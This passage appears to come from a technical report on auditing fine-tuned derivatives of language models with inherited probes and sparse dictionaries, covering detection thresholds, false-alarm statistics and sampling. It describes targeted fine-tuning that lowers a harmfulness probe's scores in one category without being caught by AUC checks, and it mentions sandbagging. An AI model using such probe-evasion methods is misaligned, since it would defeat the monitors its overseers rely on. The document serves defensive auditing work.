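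The remaining checks require running the fine-tuned model. The auditor measures the dictionary's reconstruction error on harmful requests and refusals. The auditor also measures the probe's false-positive rate on stored harmless prompts, resets the probe's threshold if necessary, and then measures what share of labelled harmful prompts the probe still detects.

That last measurement should be made at the threshold in use, not with AUC. For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the median share of positive cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. For the harmfulness probes, the declines were 0.024 and 10 percentage points.

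The auditor should also examine each category of harm separately. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower a probe's scores in one category while leaving the rest of the model nearly unchanged. They targeted three categories, with five runs at each of two strengths. At the greater strength, the attack succeeded against one category, in three of the five runs. Checks on the AUC and on harmless prompts did not detect the successful attacks. They then measured detection on 47 to 99 held-out harmful prompts per category and flagged an update if detection in any category fell too far. This check caught every successful attack, but they designed it after seeing the attacks and did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

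Fifty prompts give only a rough estimate of the probe's detection rate. If the probe catches 75% of a category, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points with 50 prompts and about 4 points with 400. Running the same prompts on the source model removes some of the noise from the comparison between the two models.

| Check | Result that should prompt action | Action | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent and configuration | No match to the source's weights, or a different width, layer count or vocabulary | Build new tools, or leave the model outside the scheme | Tested methods for descent; requiring them is an inference |
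| Reconstruction error on safety-related text | Worse than on every harmless model in the validation study | Adjust the dictionary and recheck its descriptions | Standard measure; the limit is an inference |
| False-positive rate on harmless prompts | At least doubled or halved | Reset the threshold | Tested by Shire and Kim |
| Detection of harmful prompts after the reset | Down by 10 points or more overall | Refit the probe | Tested measure; the limit is an inference |
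| Detection in a single category | Down by 10 points or more while the others hold | Full audit | Inference from Shire and Kim's attack |
| Suspicious score or feature | Still present after the repairs above | Full audit | Inference |

The limit in the reconstruction row comes from the validation study. The study's harmless models show how much ordinary fine-tuning of that class changes each measurement, so a derivative far outside their range probably belongs to another class, even if it is labeled otherwise. The auditor could use this range to decide whether a derivative is of the same kind without relying on the platform's categories, though no one has shown how well this would work.

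Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning, with lighter spot checks after quantisation.

### Screening ten thousand derivatives

Whether screening is practical depends largely on the false-alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 derivatives are bad and the tool detects 90% of them. The table compares two per-model false-alarm rates.

| | 1% of harmless models flagged | 15% of harmless models flagged |
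|---|---|---|
| Bad models flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless models flagged | about 100 | about 1,490 |
| Share of flagged models that are bad | 31% | 3% |
| Share of unflagged models that are bad | 0.05% | 0.06% |
| Work to audit every flagged model | 6,900 hours | 73,800 hours |

The last row assumes 48 hours per model, the time the human auditors took in the sandbagging game. At 1,800 hours a year, the work would take one person about 4 years at the lower rate and 41 years at the higher one. The two rates resemble those in the largest rise Shire and Kim found, but theirs were shares of prompts, so the table doesn't predict how many models would be flagged after such a shift.

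A clean result is almost equally informative in both columns, because bad models are rare and the tool misses five of them either way. A high false-alarm rate mainly wastes auditors' time, which a quick second test could reduce. If that test cleared 90% of the harmless models and kept 90% of the bad ones, with errors unrelated to those of the inherited tool, about 21% of the models still flagged in the right-hand column would be bad, instead of 3%. Black-box questioning is a reasonable candidate because it doesn't use activations.

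### Estimating misses with random refits

Planted models show how often the tool misses behaviours that the testers thought of. To look for other misses, the auditor can choose some of the derivatives that passed at random and examine them more closely. In the example with 1% false alarms, about 9,855 derivatives pass. If M of them are bad and the auditor examines n, the chance of finding none of the bad ones is about

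(1 − n/9,855)^M.

With 300 full audits, which would take 14,400 hours, this chance stays above 5% for M up to 96. An auditor who found no bad derivatives in that sample therefore couldn't rule out that the tool had caught 45 and missed 96, a miss rate of 68%. When bad derivatives are this rare, a random sample of full audits can reveal a massive failure but can't confirm a low miss rate.

An auditor who already has labelled prompts could instead refit the probe on 3,000 of the derivatives that passed. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the refitted probes would flag about 30 harmless models, which would take 1,440 hours to audit. If none of the flagged models were bad, values of M above 8 would be implausible, and the miss rate would be at most 8/(45 + 8) = 15%. But this counts only misses that a refitted probe would have caught, so the auditor would also need some full audits to find bad models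 that both versions of the probe overlook.

Auditors have to draw the sample at random from the derivatives that passed. They may also want to examine the most downloaded models, where a miss would affect more people, but they should leave those results out of the estimate. This use of random refits is an inference from ordinary sampling methods, and the resources it requires depend on the assumed numbers.

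### What a regulator could accept from a pass

A pass could support the narrow claim that these exact files descend from a named source model and fall within a tested class, and that a tool that missed at most 5% of listed planted behaviours in that class raised no alarm. A regulator could accept this as a reason to put off a full audit of a low-risk derivative, or to examine other models first. It would not show that the derivative is safe, and it could not replace behavioural tests of a product whose failures could seriously harm people.

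A pass also could not be conclusive if the producer had reason to deceive. A regulator that suspected this could require a full audit regardless of the tool's results. It could also have someone other than the producer run the checks, on prompts the producer has not seen. The testers could publish the validation results, including misses and false alarms, while keeping those prompts private.

The certificate should identify the files by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the files change, and should record the tool's version, threshold and chat template. A new version of the derivative would have to pass the checks for individual derivatives again, since even a short training run can make the threshold unreliable.
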